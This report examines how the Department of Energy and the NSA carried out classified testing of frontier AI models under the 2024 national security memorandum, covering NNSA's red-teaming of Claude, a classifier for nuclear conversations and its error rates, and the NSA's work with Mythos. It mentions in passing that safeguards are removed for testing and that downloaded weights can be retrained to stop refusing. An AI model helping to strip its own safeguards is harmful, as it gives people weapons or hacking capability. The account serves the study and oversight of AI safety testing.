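# Classified AI testing by the Department of Energy and the NSA under the 2024 national security memorandum: orders, delivery and replacement

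## What the 2024 memorandum ordered, and by when

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on artificial intelligence, on October 24, 2024. Most of it concerned how the government should buy, use and protect AI, but Section 3.3 ordered federal agencies to test whether the most capable AI models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The Department of Energy (DOE) was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was responsible for testing offensive cyber risks in classified settings. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for unclassified testing and relations with the AI companies. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026, and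 replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Whether the agencies did what Biden ordered depends partly on how the orders were worded. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses firm verbs for some tasks and softer ones for others, and it calls for several reports without requiring their publication. It also has a classified annex. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the release, officials said the annex mainly addresses adversary threats. The main testing orders are therefore probably all in the public text, though an outsider cannot check.

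### Why test in classified settings

Large AI companies test their own models for dangerous knowledge, but they can do only limited testing on nuclear weapons. To grade a model's answer on weapon design, a tester has to know the right answer, and much of that is "restricted data", the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects. The questions can be sensitive too, because a well-chosen one reveals which step is hard.

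OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, illustrates how much a company can test without such access. OpenAI gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions written by a nuclear engineer at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on nonproliferation, and the other had 87 that required expert or hands-on knowledge. OpenAI used no classified information or restricted data, and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess about the steps of weapons development. It judged that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require DOE's involvement.

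Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reached much the same view. In Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company calls these risks challenging for a private firm to evaluate alone. Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear threats, which had been red-teaming Claude since April 2024, six months before the memorandum, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). (Red-teaming means that experts deliberately try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model.)

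The case for secrecy in cyber testing is similar but weaker, because many hacking exercises are public. OpenAI ran GPT-4.5 through more than a hundred of them. But companies usually lack intelligence about which networks foreign hackers are targeting and with what tools. A tester who has it can check whether a model would speed up an operation that an adversary might actually run.

### Who was to test what

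AISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dated from Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). One official on the press call described NSM-25 as a "formal charter" for the institute. Section 3.3(c) made AISI the AI companies' main point of contact for testing and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests before release. These tests covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the ability of models to act on their own, but expressly excluded nuclear risk.

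The memorandum divided testing by type of risk. DOE alone was responsible for nuclear and radiological risk, including the unclassified tests. For cyber risk, AISI was responsible for unclassified tests and the NSA's AI Security Center, announced in September 2023, for classified ones. AISI was also responsible for unclassified tests of chemical and biological weapons risk, but no agency was yet responsible for the classified ones. For those, the White House ordered a roadmap and a pilot project rather than a standing capability.

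Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests also had to send AISI the results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, it was to tell the developer primarily through AISI. In its *Fact Sheet* (2024), the White House promised "strengthened and streamlined mechanisms" for AISI to work with the intelligence community, the Defense Department and DOE. Slides from NIST list coordination with the NSA and DOE on test planning among AISI's tasks.

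The memorandum ordered the NSA to develop the classified cyber capability "in coordination with AISI", so if the capability never appeared, the NSA was the agency that failed to deliver it. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead describes the capability as something AISI had to develop in collaboration with the AI Security Center.

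Section 3.3(d) left agencies free to test AI systems that they were thinking of buying, and kept that work separate from AISI's. An NSA or DOE trial of a chatbot for its own staff is therefore procurement testing, and does not show that the agency was testing for the dangers in section 3.3(f).

### The tasks and their dates

The White House set its deadlines in days from signature. The calendar dates below follow from October 24, 2024.

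| Agency | Operative verb | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | "shall develop" | Capability for rapid, systematic classified testing of models for offensive cyber threats | Day 120: February 21, 2025 |
| DOE, mainly through NNSA | "shall seek to develop" | Capability for rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks | Day 120: February 21, 2025 |
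| DOE | "shall use" | Initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of its reaching NNSA | Day 180: April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | "shall pursue" | Voluntary preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release | Day 180: April 22, 2025 |
| DOE, Department of Homeland Security and AISI | "shall coordinate to develop" | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | Day 210: May 22, 2025 |
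| DOE | "shall establish" | Pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | Day 270: July 21, 2025 |
| DOE | "shall submit" | First assessment of nuclear and radiological findings for the President | Day 270: July 21, 2025 |
| AISI | "shall submit" | First report to the President on safety assessments of frontier models | Day 270: July 21, 2025 |

The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments.

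Every date in the table fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025, the earliest by 32 days. The day after the memorandum was signed, McKenzie noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (2024) that most of its deadlines fell after Biden's departure, which left much of the work to his successor's discretion. In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation expected a Trump administration to "pull the plug" and go its own way, while Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought that the parties agreed about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Wallin also warned that agencies would have to hire experts quickly and get them security clearances, which would be difficult to do in 120 days.

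The memorandum worded the orders for the two capabilities due on February 21 differently. The NSA "shall develop" its capability, while DOE "shall seek to develop" its own, so DOE would arguably still comply if it tried in earnest and failed. But sixty days later DOE "shall use" the capability to complete evaluations, which it can do only if the capability exists by then.

The order to the NSA required a testing capability and described what the tests should measure, but it set no date for a first evaluation. Read literally, the order allowed the NSA to meet its February deadline without ever testing a frontier model.

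The classified tests were voluntary for companies, like AISI's, and AISI's deadline was "subject to private sector cooperation". A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration would make the companies' commitments firmer. An official answered that talks with Congress on regulation were continuing, and that the memorandum was really about the government's own commitments. If a test was missing, a developer that declined to hand over its model could therefore be at fault. But DOE also had to be able to test open-weight models, and it needed nobody's cooperation for those because anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights").

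The White House made the whole memorandum subject to available appropriations and specified that it created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

### What DOE had to build

Before NSM-25, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already required DOE to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating whether AI output could pose nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. An agreement with the Commerce Department, signed in July and August 2024 and released by the Department of Energy (2024), describes DOE as already having capabilities to test the national security threats that AI poses. NSM-25 added a specification for the testing, a deadline and a requirement to continue it.

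The specification called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests and use restricted data and classified threat information. DOE was to create automated evaluations, which a computer can run on each new model without a new team of experts, and update them regularly. DOE also needed an interface through which human red-teamers could probe a model by hand. Automated tests are quick and allow comparison between models, but a weapons expert can follow up on an odd answer in a way that a fixed set of questions can't.

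The memorandum also ordered DOE to establish the "technical and legal tooling" for moving government, open-weight and proprietary models to its facilities quickly and securely. A proprietary model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and the memorandum counts weights among the artifacts that would let someone else recreate or use a model at much lower cost. A company would want terms for protecting its weights before sending them anywhere, and a lab that holds weapons data has its own rules about what it allows on its computers.

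DOE had to test each model without significant modifications and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing only the finished product can mislead, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals hide what the model can do. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, the version without safeguards scored 59% on one stage of a biological-threat test, while the version with safeguards scored zero on every stage because it refused to answer. Someone who stole a model's weights or downloaded an open-weight model could try to train it to stop refusing.

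The day after the signing, DOE described its new role without the memorandum's qualifications. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), it said it would "lead", through NNSA, the safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government.

The chemical and biological work was at an earlier stage. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), the roadmap had to consider the scope and priority of classified evaluations, the handling of sensitive information, how to sustain the methods over time, and how to keep others from mistaking the evaluations for weapons development. From outside, testing whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous looks a lot like research into making such a pathogen.

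### Reports, and one model followed through

Section 3.3 required DOE, but not the NSA, to report to the President. DOE's first assessment was due by July 21, 2025, with further assessments at least once a year after that. Each had to summarise the findings on every model tested in the previous 12 months, recommend whether corrective action was necessary, and state whether the testing methods were good enough.

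The NSA also had to report on its work, but under a weaker requirement than DOE's. Section 6 of the memorandum required the Defense Department, Commerce, DOE, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and others to give the President a detailed account of their work on every task, also by day 270 and then annually for at least five years. The NSA had to write its own account, which the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office would each append in full to theirs. That account had to cover the NSA's activities but did not have to include findings on each model. NSA findings could still reach the President indirectly, because AISI's annual report had to summarise the assessments that other agencies shared with it.

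Suppose a company delivers a new frontier model to NNSA, at the right classification level, on May 1, 2025. NNSA has until May 31 to complete its initial evaluation. If it finishes on the last day, it has until June 30 to send the results to AISI. The findings go into the assessment that DOE must give the President by July 21.

If the delivery were instead on July 10, 2025, the evaluation would be due on August 9 and AISI should have the results by September 8, but DOE could hold the findings for its next annual assessment, due by July 21, 2026. Trump rescinded the memorandum more than six weeks before that date, so only one round of the annual reports came due.

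The 30-day period starts when the model arrives, so it never starts if the company doesn't send one. No step requires anyone to tell the public, so evidence of delivery has to come from budgets, testimony, company announcements and the occasional official statement. Four questions help sort that evidence for each task.

1. Does the capability exist? The order was for "rapid systematic" testing, so a single exercise with one company is only partial evidence.
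2. Has the agency used it on a frontier model? Tests of older or narrower systems do not count, and neither do procurement trials.
3. Was it ready on time? For both the NSA and DOE that means February 21, 2025. A test that an agency first mentions a year later may prove that the capability exists without proving that the agency met its deadline.
4. Did the agency report the results, to AISI within 30 days and, in DOE's case, to the President by July 21, 2025?

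## Nuclear and radiological testing: the evidence from the Department of Energy

NNSA has tested at least one company's frontier models in a classified setting, and it began doing so before Biden ordered it to. It is much less certain whether NNSA could quickly test any model this way, as NSM-25 required. DOE told Congress in 2025 that it already had a framework for such assessments. But the description of an NNSA technology project that started at the end of that year suggests that the agency lacked the computing infrastructure to evaluate models rapidly.

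### Red-teaming Claude

NNSA tested whether people could misuse Claude models for ends such as developing a nuclear weapon. It started with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced that June. The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The company used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Axios reported the work in November 2024, the month after Biden signed the memorandum.

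Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from being seen to take the risk seriously. But Wendin Smith, NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, also told Axios on the record that the agency's expertise was well suited to this type of evaluation.

The tests therefore did not begin with the memorandum, which at most turned a pilot with one willing company into a standing duty. The pilot was due to run through February 2025, when DOE's general testing capability was also due. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue after the change of president.

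In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude for a year before the two began designing safeguards together, and that the evaluations were continuing. Counting from April 2024, that year ended in April 2025, so NNSA was probably still testing Claude around April 22, when DOE's first evaluations under the memorandum were due.

This is good evidence that NNSA used its expertise on a frontier model. It doesn't show whether NNSA met the 30-day limit for an initial evaluation, because neither account gives the date NNSA received a model or finished with it. Anthropic also withheld the pilot's findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

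In its system card for o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation "will require collaboration" with DOE. It made the same point about GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If DOE had already tested those models, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to mention it, although a classified test might never appear in a public document. The public evidence of NNSA testing around the February deadline therefore covers only Anthropic.

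NNSA announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a DOE weapons laboratory, had launched OpenAI's frontier models on its Venado supercomputer, under a partnership that would also serve the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The laboratories wanted the models as research tools, so this doesn't count as testing for danger. But it is relevant to the part of the order about "technical and legal tooling" for bringing proprietary models into DOE facilities, because a leading company and a weapons laboratory were evidently able to agree on terms.

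### A framework to "maintain"

DOE's budget requests are the best public evidence that the testing was more than a project with one company. Its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* covers the year that began in October 2025. The document refers to an executive order on the nuclear industry that Trump signed in May 2025, so DOE finished it at least three months after the February deadline.

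The request assigns the work to Nuclear Threat Science, an NNSA subprogram whose main job is to understand and defeat improvised nuclear devices, radiological dirty bombs, and lost or stolen weapons. It works with the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it is a sensible choice for tests that depend on weapons knowledge. DOE describes the subprogram as NNSA's lead on how AI, and large language models in particular, change the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

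DOE said the money would let Nuclear Threat Science "maintain" a framework for judging how much AI might help an adversary's nuclear work. DOE calls the framework comprehensive, "scalable" and "repeatable". It also planned to develop and retain nuclear experts who could promptly evaluate frontier models at the appropriate level of classification.

The word "maintain" implies that DOE already had a framework, and "scalable" and "repeatable" come close to the "rapid systematic" testing in the memorandum. This supports the view that some capability existed by the middle of 2025. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a framework could be a written method and a group of trained people, without the automated tests and secure interface that the memorandum specified. DOE was also asking for money, and it gave no date for when the framework was ready.

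The budget figures don't show how much NNSA spent on testing AI. Nuclear Threat Science received $147.979 million in fiscal 2025, and DOE asked for $190.542 million for fiscal 2026. The requested increase of about $42.6 million was for the whole subprogram, including experiments on nuclear materials and a new programme of weapons assessments for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Congress provided the same amount as the year before, so any growth in AI testing within the subprogram's own budget had to be funded by spending less on its other work.

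### The classifier for nuclear conversations

In August 2025 NNSA and Anthropic announced an AI classifier developed through their partnership. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

NNSA first used its red-teaming to draw up a list of nuclear risk indicators, features that might distinguish an attempt to develop a weapon from a student's question about reactors. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier.

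NNSA could not release classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

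The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, passed the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the benign ones. The "96% accuracy" in the announcement comes from the 96.2% of all labels that were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% error the wrong way round and then corrected it.

That 96% depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the published percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. The share in real traffic is far lower, since Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. On a service with millions of harmless conversations, even a much lower rate would produce many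 false alarms.

Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

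These numbers don't measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or how well NNSA tests models. The classifier monitors exchanges between a user and a model, whereas the memorandum ordered the ability to find out quickly whether an unfamiliar model could help someone build a weapon. NNSA and Anthropic announced the classifier 16 months after their work began, so it is little evidence of how quickly NNSA can test a model.

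Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. But filters wouldn't help much with open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer without one. That was part of the reason DOE had a duty to test open-weight models.

The classifier shows that NNSA learned enough from its red-teaming to give a developer practical guidance. That benefit to safety came through direct contact between NNSA and the company. The classifier doesn't show that NNSA sent its results to AISI within 30 days.

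### The infrastructure project

The evidence most awkward for DOE comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to upgrade government agencies' computer systems. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes an NNSA project that started in December 2025. It describes the agency's problem as limited AI development infrastructure that "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats".

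The $28.372 million project covers three workstreams. One would automate the tracking of wildfires near nuclear sites and elsewhere. Another would move a tool for assessing radiological accidents from desktop software to the cloud. Only the third concerns AI infrastructure, which NNSA hopes to use to build, deploy and test models rapidly. The fund gives no separate figure for this workstream. NNSA had committed about $7.8 million across all three as of the fund's latest published figures.

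Ten months after the February 2025 deadline, NNSA was starting a project because it could not evaluate models rapidly. DOE could have met the deadline in full only if it had built that capability by February and then lost it, which seems unlikely. NNSA probably missed at least the "rapid" part of the requirement.

Caution is warranted because the description is a case for funding, and an agency that wants money for computers has an incentive to stress how bad its computers are. The description is also unclear about which models NNSA could not evaluate. The AI workstream includes building NNSA's own systems to detect or mitigate nuclear threats, and some of the testing would be to check that those systems don't introduce new risks. The complaint might therefore concern NNSA's own tools as much as commercial frontier models. But the fund also describes a gap in NNSA's ability to assess evolving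 technological risks, which sounds closer to the task in the memorandum.

The two descriptions can both be accurate, since DOE told Congress that it had a framework and the fund describes a shortage of infrastructure. NNSA may well have had the experts, the method and a secure arrangement with Anthropic, but not the computing systems to repeat the exercise quickly on each new model. That would only partly fulfill what Biden ordered, but it would not necessarily be a breach, because the order's wording was softer for DOE.

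### The dispute with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the military unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The order affected many staff at DOE laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Claude as available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

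It isn't clear what happened to the red-teaming. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. The spokesperson did not say whether NNSA had stopped testing Claude. Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the technology, so some work could have continued until late August.

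In principle, NNSA could have stopped using Claude and kept testing it, because a model that the government refuses to buy may still be dangerous if others use it. But NNSA's tests relied on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, and continuing them jointly seems hard to reconcile with an order to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology.

DOE's plans for testing outlasted the order. In April 2026, less than two months after the order, DOE sent Congress its next budget request, the *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. In the request, Nuclear Threat Science is still NNSA's lead on AI, and DOE now wants it to "advance" its assessment framework rather than just maintain it. The subprogram would inform decision-makers about how open-source and proprietary language models could affect the nuclear domain. This matches the memorandum's requirement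 to cover both kinds, although DOE names no company or model.

DOE also wants more capacity to assess whether AI tools could undermine current standards for protecting information, for example by helping an adversary make better use of openly available computer codes. This is harder than checking whether a chatbot will reveal a secret, because each piece of information might be harmless alone and the danger would come from a model's ability to combine them.

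The request for Nuclear Threat Science rose to $200.105 million and again included no figure for AI testing. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists AI spending for the whole Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account, which includes Nuclear Threat Science, as $51.5 million in fiscal 2026 and a requested $52.4 million in fiscal 2027. But those sums cover developing AI technology and buying commercial tools, so they can't be used as a testing budget either.

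### Signs of testing after June 2026

On June 30, less than four weeks after Trump replaced NSM-25, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment built with Amazon Web Services, the first authorised across the nuclear enterprise to process information classified as Secret/Restricted Data. NSM-25 had required infrastructure that could use restricted data. NNSA listed product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's purposes, but did not mention testing frontier models.

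The late arrival of that cloud is consistent with the complaint about limited infrastructure, but NNSA may have had somewhere else to run such tests before then. In its April request, DOE referred to classified computing facilities that Nuclear Threat Science could already use.

Anthropic's system cards also changed during 2026. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's June summary of its risk findings for Claude Mythos 5 covered chemical and biological weapons and the dangers of autonomous AI, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has no nuclear section in its table of contents.

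The cards follow the thresholds in Anthropic's own policy on catastrophic risks, some of which the company had revised, and the later cards measure models against chemical and biological thresholds. This may explain why the headings changed between February and June, although the timing also suggests a link to the dispute. NNSA could still have been testing Claude without any card mentioning it, but neither the cloud announcement nor the September card is evidence that it was.

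### Reports to the President, and chemical and biological testing

DOE's first assessment for the President was due on July 21, 2025. DOE's budget passages on Nuclear Threat Science don't confirm that it was delivered, and they describe advice to decision-makers only in general terms. The memorandum didn't require DOE to publish the assessment, and a summary of the nuclear weapons information each frontier model can provide would probably be classified anyway. The lack of confirmation is therefore weak evidence that DOE failed to write the assessment.

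The same is true of the results that DOE owed AISI. From November 2024, AISI chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group where agencies could exchange findings. This makes it more plausible that the results were delivered, but does not establish that NNSA sent any particular result or sent it on time.

There is even less evidence for the roadmap and pilot project on chemical and biological risks. On its undated web page *AI*, DOE claims to lead the government's nuclear and radiological testing through NNSA, but only to coordinate on "assessments of chemical, biological, and other threats". The page mentions neither the roadmap nor the pilot by name. Coordination could include writing the roadmap, but DOE's claim falls well short of showing that it had a working pilot.

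Developers meanwhile continued their own chemical and biological tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with internal and external specialists, including a team from Deloitte, and treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model did not reach the company's next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. A classified pilot would have let the government check such judgments against threat information that companies don't have.

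## Cyber testing: the evidence from the NSA and the joint task force

There is less public evidence about the NSA than about DOE. Anthropic and an NNSA official both described the nuclear red-teaming publicly, but nobody appears to have given a comparable account of the NSA running classified tests of how much a model could help hackers. Most public information concerns the AI Security Center's work on protecting AI systems, the Commerce Department's tests, or the NSA's own use of AI models. Readers can easily mistake any of these for the testing capability that the NSA had to develop by February 21, 2025.

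### What the AI Security Center is for

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He put it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with industry to protect defense contractors from foreign hackers. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reported that the announcement followed an NSA study identifying the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The original concern was therefore protecting AI from attack, whereas the testing in NSM-25 concerned the use of AI to carry out attacks.

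Nakasone did plan for some evaluation. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* lists "evaluation methodology" among the things the center would develop, but the aim was to help national security agencies and defense contractors adopt AI securely. For that purpose, a tester might check whether an outsider could steal a model or trick it into leaking data. NSM-25 instead directed the NSA to find out how far a model, if misused, "could accelerate offensive cyber operations", which even a well-protected model could do.

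Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, also emphasised protection. In 2024 he said the center could provide value by protecting intellectual property and defending models so that they are "being used properly", according to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. The remark about proper use comes closer to the problem of misuse, but it does not describe a test. The NSA's web page on the center gives its goal as defending the nation's AI.

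The memorandum, as published by the American Presidency Project, required the NSA to carry out classified testing through the center. In a separate paragraph, it also required the agency to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities through the center, where appropriate. Any advice the NSA has published on securing AI systems may count towards the guidance task, but it is not evidence of classified testing.

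Congress gave the center a basis in law in December 2024, two months after Biden signed the memorandum. It did so in section 6504 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, within the part of the act that the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reproduces. The NSA's director had 90 days to establish a center that had already existed for more than a year. AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the center's functions:

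- developing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security;
- promoting secure adoption of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems; and
- any other functions that the director considers appropriate.

The list in section 6504 doesn't include testing models' offensive ability, so the NSA could comply fully with the section without testing any models. The omission doesn't show that the center wasn't testing, because the catch-all allowed the director to add this work and the President had already ordered it. The center survived the end of NSM-25 because the statute bars the director from closing it until three years after the act became law. Before closing it, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees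 a report giving the reasons.

In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress added a duty to write guidance on AI security, which again is not testing. Section 704 of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would have the center offer academic and private-sector researchers a subsidised test-bed, where they could test companies' proprietary models before release if the companies agreed. Other federal agencies could use it at cost. The director would also have to share guidance, informed by that testing, to help companies stop foreign actors from using their models for hacking, weapons development or surveillance.

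The bill would add the testing of models before release to the center's statutory functions for the first time, since the list otherwise still has its three original items. The proposal is weak evidence about the NSA's existing capability. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee can receive classified briefings, so they may have known that the NSA had no suitable facility, or they may have wanted outsiders to have something like the one it already had.

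Section 704 is probably still a proposal. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 20, 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version that July, according to Vance (2026) in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Congress passed the fiscal 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defense act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the fiscal 2027 defense bill had passed the House but had only cleared committee in the Senate.

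### The TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI's evaluations

The NSA was supposed to develop its testing capability in coordination with AISI, and the two had a formal channel for this well before the deadline. On November 20, 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. The first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, DOE and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the taskforce as a way to put the memorandum's approach into practice. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

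AISI expected the taskforce's members to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Cybersecurity was one of the subjects. But the announcement described planned work, and NIST's later update reports only that the membership had grown. The NSA's membership put it in a position to coordinate with AISI, but is not evidence that the agency had built anything.

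More is known about AISI's own work after the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which evaluators need for a serious test of offensive ability.

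It is hard to credit the NSA with much of this work, because NIST's announcement doesn't name the agency or break down the 40 evaluations by subject or classification. Most may have been unclassified, since the memorandum gave AISI the job of unclassified testing. An agreement that "supports" classified testing removes a legal obstacle, but CAISI didn't say how many classified tests had taken place, if any.

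The most direct evidence linking the NSA to CAISI's testing comes from *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 overview by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. It cites unnamed reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. This is plausible, and the NSA's role might be hidden by design, because the memorandum made AISI the companies' main point of contact. The NSA could have supplied the questions and cleared staff for one of CAISI's 40 tests without the public knowing.

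Even so, the count dates from more than 14 months after the NSA's deadline. If NSA staff joined some of those evaluations, that would be evidence that the agency had tested frontier models by May 2026, but it would not show what the agency could do in February 2025.

### The NSA's own use of frontier models

In 2026 the NSA began working with Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most obvious candidates for testing. Anthropic had withheld the first version from public release because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* cites an April Axios report that the NSA was using a preview version.

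In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The engineers were also helping to build custom applications (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations. Trump had earlier told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the NSA had obtained exceptions.

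Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* summarises an August New York Times report in which current and former officials described the use of Mythos as experimental. The NSA was using it to test the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

That last activity comes close to what NSM-25 ordered, because an agency that measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in a foreign network also learns what the model could do for a foreign hacker. But an operator wants to know whether Mythos is useful for a particular job, and can stop testing once it proves useful. A tester working under NSM-25 needed a procedure that would give comparable results for many models, including ones the NSA had no wish to use, and had to pass the results to AISI within 30 days.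 The press accounts mention no such procedure, though they make it likely that by the spring of 2026 the NSA had staff who could judge a model's offensive ability.

The NSA also depended on others for access to AI models. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. A similar dispute could interrupt a testing programme that relies on voluntary access.

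The NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command, formed a joint task force to assess how they could safely run commercial AI models on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both organisations, announced it in an internal email in the first half of 2026. The AI Security Center would provide most of the technical expertise. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* attributes the story to Politico, which cited three people familiar with the effort.

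The task force was studying the danger to the government's own networks. It would have to consider, for example, whether a model might expose secrets to people without the right clearance. Cyber Command's spending also suggests a focus on the government's own systems. In 2026 it had dedicated funding for AI programs for the first time, and was using it to pilot commercial models and build systems that let operators switch between them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

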